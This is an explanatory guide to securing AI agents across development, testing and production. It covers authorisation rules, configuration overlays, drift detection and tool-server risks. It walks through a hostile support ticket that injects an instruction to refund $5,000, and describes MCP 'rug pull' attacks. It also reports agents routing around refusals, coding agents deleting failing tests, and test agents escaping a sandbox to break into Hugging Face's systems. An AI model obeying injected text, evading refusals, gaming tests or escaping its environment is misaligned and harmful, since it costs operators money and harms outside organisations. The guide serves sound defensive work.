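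Refusals come first, so a careless "allow" rule at step 4 can't override them. The weak point is the end of step 6, where a tool runs if no rule mentions it and nobody has marked it. A team should mark every tool that spends money or deletes data, or add a general rule that refuses anything the other rules don't cover.

Agentao records each decision in an append-only log before the call runs, then adds the call's start and outcome. Users can cancel a call or a whole task if the tool supports it. After a refusal, Agentao instructs the model not to try the same thing another way, but the model may not comply. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on by a different route.

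In one of the paper's examples, a support agent drafts replies to customers. Agentao lets it send a reply only if the call contains a confidence value of at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues present this as separating the model's judgement from the application's authority. But the model writes the confidence value itself, so a ticket that gets it to send a harmful reply can probably also get it to write 0.95. The rule therefore protects very little, even though Agentao enforces it perfectly. A sounder rule would use facts that the application looks up, such as whether the reply promises money. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how well Agentao blocks harmful calls or how much it slows an agent down.

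### A 5,000-dollar refund

Suppose a restaurant has bought $5,000 of tableware from the shop. It opens a ticket about one chipped plate and adds a line telling "support staff" to refund the whole order. The refund service normally refuses refunds above $50, but a faulty update has removed that limit. The order is attached to the ticket and belongs to the restaurant, so the refund meets the service's other conditions. The table shows what each layer would do on its own if the agent obeyed the ticket.

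| Layer | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|
| Instruction to stay below 50 dollars | None, since the agent has followed the ticket instead |
| Container or virtual machine | None, since the agent uses its proper refund tool |
| Egress allowlist | None, since the refund service is on the list |
| Read-only default | None, since refunds are an exception the shop has made |
| 20 refunds an hour | None, since this is a single call |
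| 500 dollars a day | Stops it |
| Dry run | Shows the amount, but stops it only if a person or a rule objects |
| One-day delay for large refunds | Stops it if someone cancels in time |
| Ana's approval | Stops it if she reads the request |
| Backup of the order database | None, since the money has gone |
| Log | Lets the shop discover it and ask for the money back |
| Stopping the agent | Prevents the next one, and this one if it is still waiting |

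The daily cap is the only one of these protections that works without anyone monitoring it, so it must not depend on the code that the faulty update changed. If the payment provider allows it, the shop could pay refunds from a separate account that never holds more than 500 dollars.

Ana can catch a wrong refund more easily if the approval request states the amount and the reason. She is unlikely to approve "Refund 5,000 dollars for one chipped plate?" by mistake, but she could easily accept "Allow the refund tool to run?", especially if it is the sixtieth request of the day.

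Restoring the order database from the previous evening's backup could even make things worse, because it would erase the record of the refund and the agent might pay it again.

A different attack would reverse many of these results. If the ticket had told the agent to send customers' details to an outside address, the daily cap would not have helped, but the egress allowlist would have blocked the transfer.

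## Which settings should be the same in every environment, and which must differ?

The shop's refund rule and daily cap protect its money only if they are the same in production as they were in testing. Most of an agent's other settings control either how it behaves, which should be the same in every environment, or what it can reach, which should differ. A few settings, such as rate limits, can differ if somebody records how and why.

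### Settings to keep identical

Behaviour settings belong to a version of the agent and move with it from one environment to the next. Development may run version 15 while production still runs version 14. When version 15 reaches production, its behaviour settings should be exactly the ones the team tested.

The authorisation logic, above all, should be the same in every environment. If the test refund service didn't check that the order belongs to the ticket, the kettle refund would succeed there, and the team couldn't tell whether production would refuse it. Even the rule's environment condition can be identical if it requires the environment named in the token to match the one where the service runs.

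Tool definitions should be the same in every environment because the model chooses tools partly by their descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so new wording can change what an agent does even when the tool's code stays the same. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions. Extra tools cause a similar problem. If programmers add a "reset orders" tool for convenience, the test agent has an option that the live agent won't have.

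Changes to the model version and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) can combine to affect the agent's behaviour. *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of an IT support agent. A prompt update accidentally drops the instruction to escalate unresolved issues, a model upgrade changes how the agent interprets "escalate", and tickets disappear unnoticed until users complain. The shop should specify an exact model version, because a label such as "latest" can start pointing to a different model overnight. A cheaper model is good enough for checking that a tool connects, but tests with it reveal little about how the live agent will behave.

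Checks on tool calls interrupt programmers' work, so programmers are often tempted to turn them off in development. They may then build tools that depend on calls that the production checks will block. When those calls fail at release, the quickest fix is to weaken the production checks.

The log format should also match. If the test log records refunds in dollars and the production log records them in cents, an alert for refunds above 50 will work in testing but go off for nearly every refund in production. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends logging all of an agent's tool calls, external requests and outputs centrally, in enough detail to investigate an incident. A team can rehearse an investigation in testing only if the test logs contain the same fields as the production logs.

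### Settings that must always differ

Each environment should have its own secrets, identities, data and service addresses. A new control in the September changes to the Australian manual prohibits sharing an application's credentials across development, testing, staging and production. Another control recommends a register of each agent's owner, identities, credentials, tools and permissions. The shop would list three identities for its support agent, one for each environment.

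Each environment needs its own addresses and its own credentials. If only the addresses differ, one wrong line in a settings file can send a test refund to the live service, which will accept it. If the credentials differ too, the live service refuses the request. PocketOS lacked this second safeguard. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* points out that nothing separated the environments at the level of the delete request.

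An agent's data includes its memory, if it keeps notes between sessions. AWS's *Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that test attacks can contaminate a memory shared with production and affect how the agent later treats real users. Suppose a tester's hostile ticket causes the shop's agent to note that "kettle refunds need no check". If the test and live agents share a memory, the live agent could later read that note.

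### Settings that may differ if the team declares it

A declared difference is a setting that the team intends to differ between environments and has recorded as such. The record should give the value, the reason and the person responsible. Without this record, nobody can later tell a deliberate difference from configuration drift.

Limits are the most common example. AWS's *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* lists identical scaling in every environment as a mistake, because it either wastes money in development or slows production down when traffic rises. The shop might lower its cap of 20 refunds an hour to three in testing, so a test reaches the cap within seconds. The same code enforces the cap in both environments, and one slower test can use the real number. The 50-dollar limit should be the same in every environment because it is part of the refund rule.

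Test doubles, which are stand-ins for real services, also belong in this group. In development, the shop's test double should replace only the payment provider. If the refund service still applies its rule first, programmers can see the kettle refund fail before the code leaves their machines.

Debugging features need the most care. Detailed error pages help programmers, but the one that SRLabs found on a live server exposed an administrator's credentials. The shop can allow detailed error pages in development and turn them off everywhere else. No environment should have a switch that skips the refund rule for debugging, because someone could leave it on.

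### One base and three overlays

If a team edits a separate configuration file by hand for each of the three environments, the files will soon differ in settings that should be the same. It is safer to keep one shared base file and a small overlay for each environment that contains only the settings specific to it. A program combines the base with the right overlay whenever the team deploys the agent.

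In the table, a dash means that the environment uses the base value.

| Setting | Base | Development | Testing | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, system prompt and tools | Exact versions | – | – | – |
| Refund rule and other checks | Five conditions, 50-dollar limit | – | – | – |
| Log format | One set of fields | – | – | – |
| Agent's identity | Empty | development/support-agent | testing/support-agent | production/support-agent |
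| Payment key | Empty | Not needed | Vault path testing/payment-key | Vault path production/payment-key |
| Order database | Empty | Practice database | Test database | Live database |
| Payment provider | Empty | Stand-in | Test mode | Live mode |
| Refunds per hour | 20 | – | 3 | – |
| Detailed error pages | Off | On | – | – |

The empty cells are deliberate, because the deployment should fail if someone forgets to name a database in the testing overlay. A default would be dangerous because it would most likely be the live database. For settings that do have a default, the base should hold the production value or a stricter one, so that a missing line leaves error pages off, for example.

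The program that combines the files should also reject any overlay that changes a setting it isn't allowed to change. Otherwise a programmer could temporarily put a different system prompt in the development overlay and forget to remove it. AWS's *Establish consistent configuration management practices* recommends checking configurations before deployment against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the allowed settings and their possible values. The shop's schema could allow a testing overlay to set refunds per hour to any number from 1 to 20, but not to change any setting in the first three rows.

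The overlays contain the vault paths to secrets, not the secrets themselves, so they can all go into version control. A reviewer can then see every difference between testing and production by reading two short files.

### Access rules as code

Policy as code means keeping access rules in version control and testing them like other software. The shop would write its refund rule in a file and add tests such as these.

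- The service allows 18 dollars for the mug on ticket 4127.
- It refuses 35 dollars for the kettle on ticket 4131.
- It refuses 51 dollars, even if the customer paid 60.
- It refuses a request made after Ana's delegation has expired.
- The production service refuses a token from the test environment.

The third test would have caught the faulty update that let a $5,000 refund through in the earlier example. The build system runs all the tests after every change and stops the release if one fails.

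The fourth test is based on another control in the September changes, which limits each tool call to the permissions that both the user's access rights and the agent's task allow. Making this rule a test means it is checked every time, without relying on people to remember it from a policy document.

Developers should write at least as many tests for actions that should be refused as for actions that should be approved. Customers complain when a rule blocks legitimate refunds, so developers soon notice the problem, but nobody complains when a rule allows too much. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends both kinds of test for input validation rules, and the same reasoning applies to rules for agents.

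Passing tests show only that the rule handles the cases someone thought of. A newer risk is that a coding agent asked to "make the tests pass" can change the rule or delete the failing test. The Australian manual recommends peer review of all security-related components. For the refund rule and its tests, the shop should require a human reviewer and configure its repository to block any change until that person approves it.

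Prompts can go through the same process, but their tests are weaker. AWS says prompts have no formal structure or validation rules and are hard to test by conventional means. The service consistently accepts or refuses a given request, whereas a prompt can work in only 48 trials out of 50.

### Promoting the same build

Even with identical settings, a team can release a different program from the one it tested if it rebuilds the software for production and the build picks up a newer version of some library. It is safer to build once and release the exact package that was tested.

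1. The build system assembles the agent's code, tool definitions, prompt and refund rule into one package, with every outside library fixed at an approved version.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the package changes, and signs it.
3. The test environment runs the package with the testing overlay.
4. If the results are good enough, a person approves the release.
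5. Production checks the signature and the hash, then runs the same package with the production overlay.
6. The new version first handles a small share of tickets. If it does worse than the old one, the shop switches back.

The September changes to the Australian manual add two recommended controls that support this process: fixing libraries at approved versions and using reproducible builds, which let an independent party confirm that a released package came from the stated source code. The guidance on agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommends that a running agent prove it is running the expected, unmodified code.

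For step 4, AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* suggests pass thresholds for how often the agent completes its task, picks the right tool and makes things up. Because loose thresholds let bad versions pass and tight ones block useful changes, AWS advises starting from the current agent's scores and tightening them as its record improves. It also recommends deliberately triggering a rollback, because an untested one may fail during an incident.

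The model usually can't go into the package, because it runs on the provider's servers. The package can only specify the model's exact version, so the shop has to trust the provider to keep that version unchanged. When the provider retires that version, the replacement should go through testing like any other change.

AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations* advises teams to keep prompts in a central store and have the agent refer to them by ID, so that they can change a prompt without releasing new code. This partly conflicts with promoting a single build, because if production always fetches the current prompt, the agent's behaviour can change while the package and its hash stay the same. Separate AWS guidance on secure development allows teams to keep a tested prompt in the code repository, which avoids the problem. However, the guidance notes that this makes it hard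 for colleagues who don't use programmers' tools to contribute, though they may well know better than the programmers how to word a reply to an angry customer.

A compromise is to let Ana edit drafts in the store, but tie each release to one fixed version of the prompt. Her wording then goes live only with a release, a delay that seems worth it for an agent that pays out money.

### Realistic tests without a copy of production

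The quickest way to get a realistic test environment is to copy production, including its database, settings and connections. With most software, the main danger of doing this is a leak of customers' data, but an agent also acts on the data it finds. Suppose the shop copies production while 300 tickets are open, and the test agent starts answering them. If the copied settings still contain live addresses and keys, the test agent emails real customers and pays refunds that the live agent is also paying.

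Replacing the keys prevents the double refunds but leaves the customers' details in the test environment. That is a bad place to keep them, because programmers there read detailed logs and deliberately feed the agent hostile tickets.

Official guidance differs on whether real data may leave production. The Australian Signals Directorate permits it if the other environment is at least as secure as production. *Environments*, a 2025 standard from the UK Health Security Agency, describes eight kinds of environment and allows live data only in production. Pre-production, the last stage before release, may use synthetic or anonymised data, and the other six may use only synthetic data. The British rule suits agents better, because securing a test environment tightly enough for real data would stop programmers from doing much of what they need it for.

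Synthetic data is invented, so it can't expose anybody, but the tickets people invent are tidier than real ones. Real customers paste whole email threads into a ticket, write in two languages and ask for a refund on somebody else's order. The shop can study its live tickets for such patterns and write new examples of each.

Masked data starts from real records and replaces the identifying parts, so it keeps more of this mess. The replacements have to be consistent. If customers get one false name in the tickets and another in the orders, the refund rule will reject every request, because each ticket and its order will seem to belong to different people. Masked records can also still identify someone. For example, the only order for 40 teapots may point to a particular tearoom. Under the UKHSA standard, the shop's 5,000 masked orders would be allowed only in pre-production, and only if they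 were truly anonymous. Since masking can delete attacks hidden in the data, the shop should add its own hostile tickets afterwards.

Simulated services let the team rehearse failures that a live service produces only occasionally. The shop's stand-in could sometimes withhold the confirmation, respond after 30 seconds, or reject a request because too many had arrived. The team could then see whether the agent pays twice. A simulator reflects its developers' understanding of the real service, which can be wrong or out of date, so the shop should regularly compare it with the provider's test mode. The UKHSA standard similarly recommends stand-ins in the earlier environments and non-production versions of the real services in pre-production.

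With separate cloud accounts, the test environment can have the same database names, network layout and kinds of permission as the live one. The boundary between the accounts doesn't depend on getting every permission inside them right. If PocketOS had kept staging and production in separate accounts with separate logins, and the agent had found only the staging account's token, it could have deleted only what was in staging, even if that token had been as broad as Crane's.

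Account boundaries can be crossed too. An administrator's login may work in both accounts, and a build system that deploys to both holds credentials for both. The shop should keep such credentials off any machine where an agent runs.

For the remaining differences, AWS suggests a "shadow mode", in which a new prompt or model processes live traffic without affecting users. The shop could let version 15 read real tickets and record the refunds it would have requested, while version 14 continues to handle them. Version 15 is exposed to real customers' data and real attacks, so it belongs in production, with production's protections but no connection to the payment provider.

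### What AWS and governments recommend

The most detailed guidance on managing an agent's configuration comes from the Agentic AI Lens, a set of recommendations by AWS. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* recommends that prompts, behavioural settings and tool permissions have a version history, a documented owner and a defined path from first draft to retirement. A prompt goes through AWS's four stages: draft, review, active and archived. Software should enforce the approvals between stages, because people skip steps that are only a convention.

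AWS describes five levels of maturity. Without the product names, they are roughly as follows.

| Level | How the team manages prompts and settings |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Edits them in the code or by hand in each environment, and releases changes untested |
| 2. Emerging | Keeps versions outside the code, has colleagues review changes, and can go back to an old version by hand |
| 3. Defined | Blocks promotion when automated tests fail, monitors for drift, and has tested its rollback procedure |
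| 4. Proactive | Releases changes in stages and restores approved settings automatically |
| 5. Optimized | Compares environments continuously and reverts a bad version within minutes |

AWS names services that it sells at every level from the second up, but a small team can do nearly everything in levels 2 and 3 with Git and any build system. AWS acknowledges in its secure development guidance that many teams manage prompts successfully in Git. It rates the risk of neglecting these practices as high, but gives no figures on how many incidents they prevent. The recommendations are still sensible, because they mostly apply long-established software practice to prompts. With one agent, the shop would gain most from moving from level 1 to level 3, and level 5 would probably cost it more than it saved.

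Government guidance covers many of the same topics without favouring a supplier, though no single document covers them all. The UKHSA standard requires teams to define every environment in code, document how they promote changes and make pre-production mirror production's configuration. It gives a red rating to live data outside production and to uncontrolled promotion. But it is a general software standard and has no rules for prompts or models. The Australian manual covers agents better, with controls on identities, tools and logs.

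The United States has no finished equivalent. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its standard security controls to AI. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". (NIST's "overlays" are sets of controls, unrelated to the overlays in the shop's configuration.) NIST plans one set for single agents and another for groups of agents. The draft available in October was an outline for predictive AI.

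A team could reasonably take its rules on data and promotion from UKHSA, its controls on credentials and tools from the Australian manual, and its handling of prompts from AWS.

### What can a development agent reach?

An agent in development can usually reach much more than the practice database that holds the shop's 20 made-up orders. Teams often overlook this and give agents more freedom in development because they assume nothing there is real.

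A coding agent on a programmer's laptop may be able to read saved passwords, use active cloud logins and connect to the company's internal network. The assistant in Udinmwen's report exposed live passwords while only reviewing code. In the 1Password survey, 71% of respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information, and agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they weren't approved to access, according to Help Net Security. Those figures cover agents in general, so they don't measure how much of this access began in development.

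The source code in development is real as well. The Australian manual allows changes to software only in development, so all software in production started there. A development agent that weakens the refund rule or adds a malicious library can affect production without a production credential, because the team will promote the change unless a reviewer or a test catches it.

The Georgia Technology Authority's standard requires security measures of an equal or higher level where an organisation can't physically separate development and testing, which conflicts with the idea that development can be looser. It also prohibits developers from accessing production, except for troubleshooting that the organisation records and monitors. An agent running under a developer's account should have at least the same restriction.

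The claim therefore holds for actions whose effects stay inside the environment. The shop's coding agent can delete the practice database, install libraries in its sandbox and read detailed error messages without asking. But the claim is wrong about anything that connects to systems outside the environment, such as credentials, network connections and the code repository.

Before relaxing any settings, the shop can check what the agent is able to reach outside its environment. A programmer, working from the agent's machine with the agent's permissions, lists every credential the agent could read and tries to connect to the live database, the refund service and the vault's production path. Each attempt should fail. If the programmer finds a forgotten token, the shop should revoke it before letting the agent work unsupervised.

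## How does configuration drift arise, and how is it found and corrected?

The shop's base file and overlays describe how each environment should be configured. Configuration drift arises when a person or program changes a running system without changing those files. A team finds drift by regularly comparing each running environment with its files, then either restores the approved value or approves the new one.

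### Changes that people make and forget

Configuration drift often begins with a sensible change. AWS's *Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives the examples of a guardrail setting that somebody changes during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reverses. During an outage, engineers focus on restoring the service, and afterwards nothing reminds anyone to undo the change. IBM warns that a temporary administrator credential created for such a fix may also remain valid after the work is done.

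Set-up tools can cause drift too. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs that leave a new virtual machine without its network access rules, or apply permissions to only some of the intended services. The tools may report no error.

Testing permissions can end up in production because teams grant access freely while they find out what an agent needs. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio describes organisations that plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". NHI Mgmt Group's *What breaks when Bedrock agents keep broad testing permissions in production?* adds that broad permissions make it hard to tell which ones the live service needs. The shop could start by checking its logs and withdrawing any permission that its agent hasn't used for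 a month. The agent will still have more access than it needs if it has been using a broad permission where a narrow one would do.

Such permissions count as drift only if the approved files grant less access. If the team copied these permissions into the production overlay, the files themselves are wrong, even though the system matches them.

Comparing the running allowlist with the approved one won't find an outdated entry, such as an abandoned domain, that is on both lists. If entries have expiry dates, they drop off the approved list when they expire, and a proxy that still accepts an expired address has drifted.

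### Model names and memory

Comparing configuration files won't reveal when a label such as "latest" moves to a new model. If the provider reports the exact version with each reply, the team should check that version, as well as the label in the file, against the approved one.

An agent's memory can also change its behaviour while every setting stays the same. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites simulations by Rath of 847 workflows, in which this drift reduced task success by 42%. The drift typically set in after 73 interactions, and consolidating the agents' memories reduced it by about half. Live agents may behave differently from simulated ones, but the shop can avoid much of the problem by starting each ticket from the same approved notes and adding new notes only after review.

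### Tool servers that other companies run

Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The team that runs the agent doesn't control when those tools change.

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package. According to Postmark, an impostor built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied emails to an outside server. This took only two days, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public store that distributed it. But the deletion did not remove it from computers where it was already installed, a researcher told Infosecurity Magazine (*Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals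 Emails*).

A team that had pinned an earlier version would have been safe until it upgraded. Comparing the tool's descriptions would probably not have helped, because the attacker's only change was one added line of code.

Fixing a version works for a package that runs on the team's own computers, but the operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its name. *ETDI* (2025) points out that the operator can do this after a user has approved the tool, without notifying the user or their software. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026) notes that clients, the programs that connect agents to these servers, do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. The MCP specification, as quoted in GitLab's *Implement MCP List Changed Notification handler endpoint*, recommends that servers with a notification feature tell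 clients when their tool list changes, but a dishonest operator can ignore this recommendation.

Most changes are ordinary maintenance, but they are frequent. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed another 22.1%. To measure the effect on agents, the researchers had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested 12 models before and after. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent may therefore become less reliable after passing its tests, even if its owner changes nothing.

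Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how quickly entries change in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. Within 30 days, 11.9% had changed, compared with the 35.8% expected if changes were spread randomly across servers, because a few servers change repeatedly. Only 3.3% had a new description. These descriptions are short summaries in the directory, and the study did not measure changes to the tool descriptions that a model reads.

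It is better to recheck a server's description whenever its hash changes, and the whole directory periodically, than to recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% by past changes would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

The shop can apply the same idea to its agent's tools. If it connects the agent to a courier's tracking server, it can store the approved tool names, descriptions and input formats with a hash of each. The harness compares them whenever it fetches the tool list and blocks any new or changed tool until somebody has read the new definition. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that agents can call new tools while they run, so a check at start-up isn't enough. The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) stopped tool lists from varying between connections,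 so a separate monitoring program should now receive the same tool list as the agent.

### How common is drift?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often live agents' settings depart from the approved values. Liu and Bharti counted changes to tools that agents might use, and other researchers have tested detection programs on changes the researchers had made themselves.

Surveys offer only indirect evidence of drift. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* describes a survey of 202 security and IT leaders, commissioned by the security company Cequence. Of those surveyed, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 37.6% said their organisation evaluates agents' authorisation through periodic policy reviews. The survey report attributes the incidents to a widening gap between the permissions agents have and those they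 need. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show that the gap has widened.

More is known about configuration drift in ordinary cloud systems than in agents. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) cites a 2024 industry report that two thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. Agents run on the same kind of infrastructure and add prompts, tools and models that can also change, so they probably drift at least as often.

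### The detection procedure

Drift can be stated as a set. For one environment, let S contain every setting that appears in the approved files, the running system or both. E(s) is the expected value of setting s, and O(s) is the observed value. The drifted settings are

D = { s ∈ S : O(s) ≠ E(s) }

The set of settings being compared, S, has to include those found only in the running system, or the comparison will miss a tool that someone added by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar check for whole agents, regularly reconciling the register of approved agents with those actually running.

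1. Render the expected configuration by combining the base with the environment's overlay.
2. Take a snapshot of the running configuration from the live services, using a credential that can only read.
3. Normalise both, so that "50" and "50.00" count as the same amount and the order of the tools doesn't matter. Leave out counters and timestamps, which always differ.
4. Compare them setting by setting.
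5. Remove declared differences. Those in the overlay drop out automatically, because the expected configuration already includes them. Approved temporary exceptions and routine variations, such as the number of servers, still need removing.
6. Rank what remains by risk.
7. Alert someone, or restore the approved value.

The first step, checking for drift, can fail. Bhagvanthakur's program could initially check only 20% of its test workspaces because files with necessary values were missing. Automatically finding those files raised the share to 85%. A team should treat an environment it couldn't check as a problem rather than assume it has no drift.

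Normalising data inconsistently before comparing hashes can cause false alarms. Bharti once compared hashes without first removing stray spaces, although the original program had removed them, and wrongly marked 34 of 781 records as out of date.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes software that computes one hash from 18 of an agent's settings, including its model, system prompt, tools and access level. If the hash matches the approved one, none of those settings has changed. Otherwise, the software lists the settings that differ.

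AWS recommends defining infrastructure in code and comparing running systems with those definitions. Infrastructure management tools often don't cover prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, so these have to be tracked separately. AWS also advises comparing snapshots of development, staging and production on a schedule to catch differences that build up over months.

### Forty settings and six differences

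Suppose the shop compares the 40 settings of its support agent in testing and production. Thirty-four match, and the table shows the other six.

| Setting | Testing | Production | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | testing/support-agent | production/support-agent | Yes |
| Order database | Test database | Live database | Yes |
| Payment connection | Test mode and test key | Live mode and live key | Yes |
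| Refunds per hour | 3 | 20 | Yes |
| Refund limit | 50 dollars | 5,000 dollars | No |
| Check on tool calls | Off | On | No |

When the page where Ana approves larger refunds stopped working, an engineer raised the agent's refund limit so that customers wouldn't have to wait. The page was working again by evening, but the limit stayed at 5,000 dollars. In testing, a programmer turned off the check on tool calls to investigate an error and forgot to turn it back on.

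The shop's files show which environment is wrong for each setting, which this comparison can't do. They specify a refund limit of 50 dollars and an active check on tool calls in both environments, so D contains the refund limit in production and the check in testing.

Comparing each environment with its files also finds errors that comparing environments with each other would miss. If the engineer had raised the limit in testing too, the two environments would match. If somebody had set the test environment's hourly cap to 300 instead of 3, a program that skips declared differences without checking their recorded values would miss the mistake. Comparing environments is still useful for settings that nobody has written into the files, such as a default that differs between two versions of a service.

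### When production is weaker, and when testing is

The 5,000-dollar limit makes production less secure than testing. The refund service still refuses 51 dollars in the shop's tests, but the service real customers use would allow it. The daily cap of 500 dollars, if it still works, limits the loss, though one hostile ticket could now use up the whole amount. The shop should correct the limit first.

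With the check off, the test environment is less secure than production. This gives attackers an easier way in and makes test results misleading, although no customer loses money directly. For example, the shop might reject a safe version because a hostile ticket that production would have blocked succeeded in testing.

A declared difference can be unsafe without being drift. For example, the shop might decide that its practice orders are too tidy and connect the test agent to the live order database, recording a reason and an owner in the overlay. The observed value would equal the expected one, so D would be empty, yet a tester's hostile ticket could now expose real customers' details. Someone also has to review the declarations, and an expiry date on each ensures that this happens.

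### Deciding which differences matter

Teams that get alerts for every difference will soon stop reading them. Bhagvanthakur's program, tfdrift, sorts changes to cloud systems into four levels of severity. It rates changes to access permissions and network rules as critical, for example, and new labels as low. In a test with 62 deliberate changes, 34 were automatic adjustments to the number of servers and only eight affected security. Alerting on the top two levels reduced 62 alerts to 17, and ignoring expected changes reduced them to 12. The program caught seven of the eight security changes, which is 88%, although the paper gives 94%.

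It missed a medium-rated change to the software that runs a program. Medium is also its default rating for any changed setting that its rules don't cover, and rules written for cloud systems are unlikely to cover an agent's system prompt. The shop should rank unlisted settings as high until someone has classified them. Bhagvanthakur's levels also depend on which setting changed, not on its new value, so lowering the refund limit to 40 dollars would get the same level as raising it to 5,000. It would be better to give the top level to any change that loosens a protection in production.

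In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) list settings that matter more for agents, such as tools, permissions, autonomy, memory, approval steps and logging. They wrote structured descriptions of 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to them, such as adding a tool or removing an approval. Their program identified the type of all 33. This was a fairly easy test, because the changes were to the same fields that the program compares. The program compares written descriptions, so it would find the shop's 5,000-dollar limit only if the engineer had recorded it in one.

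### Should software restore the approved settings automatically?

AWS's stated goal is to detect unauthorised or unintended changes and correct them automatically. Automatic correction closes a dangerous gap quickly, but it can also undo an urgent fix. On 11 August 2016, an automatic correction took down the discussion site Reddit. *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11* describes the sequence of events.

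1. Engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper, the system that told an "autoscaler" which servers were healthy. The autoscaler adds and removes servers automatically, so they turned it off first.
2. The software that managed Reddit's packages noticed the manual change and reversed it.
3. The autoscaler started again, read the partly moved data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds.

The site was unavailable for about an hour and a half. The Register's *reddit explains outage* (2016) reported that normal service returned three hours after the outage began. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an extract from a book on software reliability, discusses the same outage and concludes that "Automation has no judgment".

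Automatic restoration could do even more harm when an agent is under attack. If the shop blocks its agent's identity to stop fraudulent refunds, a program that restores approved settings could unblock it. The shop should therefore restore a setting automatically only when the approved value is stricter than the current one, and alert a person otherwise. Quadri applies a similar rule to risk settings in KYA, where a customer can tighten the supplier's defaults but not loosen them.

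Even a stricter setting can be wrong during an emergency. Restoring the 50-dollar limit during the outage would have blocked the refunds the engineer was trying to pay. The engineer should be able to declare a temporary exception within a minute, with the new value, a reason and an end time, such as 5,000 dollars until six o'clock. The comparison accepts that value until then and restores the old one afterwards.

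Sometimes the live value is better than the approved one, and the team should change its files rather than the live system. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) studies how AI agents can update the code to match changes made on a live system. These updates save work after a good fix, but they would also turn the forgotten 5,000-dollar limit into the approved one, and the next comparison would find no drift. A person should review each update like any other change to the refund rule.

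Restoring the limit doesn't undo any harm the higher limit has already caused. The shop also needs to know when the limit changed, so it can review every refund above 50 dollars since then. AWS recommends logging each configuration change and who made it. The log can also show whether the engineer forgot to reverse the change or somebody raised the limit on purpose.

### What a comparison misses

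A nightly snapshot misses a limit that somebody raises at noon and lowers at four, but the change log would show it. tianpan.co's *Eval-Prod Drift* (2026) also suggests computing a fingerprint of the configuration for every request, covering the model version, tool definitions, retrieval settings, guardrail version and other items. The shop could then tell which tickets the agent handled under different settings.

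Some changes leave every recorded setting the same. Quadri lists three that KYA's comparison does not catch: a provider changes the model behind the same name, a tool returns different data, or the documents that an agent searches change. The comparison also misses changes to the code behind a remote tool. To notice such changes, the shop can rerun a fixed set of tickets each week and look for different results.

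A setting can also be correct while people work around it. KYA records how much human oversight an agent had in each run and compares it with the configured level. Quadri gives the example of an agent that should share decisions with people but runs on its own 90% of the time. At the shop, the setting "Ana approves large refunds" could still be correct even if a colleague had written a script that approves everything in her queue.

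Faulty readings are another problem, especially if an AI agent does the checking. Abuzakuk and colleagues tested an ordinary agent at diagnosing cloud faults, then made one of its tools return empty results. Its accuracy at detecting faults fell from 50% to 40%. Their own system, RIVA, must check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion. With a faulty tool, it got 50% of all tasks right on average, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary agent. The tests covered cloud faults in general, not only drift, and used an older open model. The shop doesn't need a model to compare two lists of settings, though, because ordinary code can do that if it treats an empty reading as a failure and not as a match.

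The shop can also test its most important limits. Once a day, a monitoring program could request a refund of 51 dollars from the live refund service, for an order and a ticket that the shop created for the test. The service should refuse. If it pays the refund instead, the money goes back to the shop, and the shop learns the same day that the limit has changed.

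## What happens when a test environment is less protected than production?

A poorly protected test environment can endanger production systems, including those of companies uninvolved in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, the agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own tests and found that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems.

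### How OpenAI set up the test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it switched safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The test agents had none of the protections in OpenAI's products, which use classifiers to block dangerous requests, system prompts that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky tool calls. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

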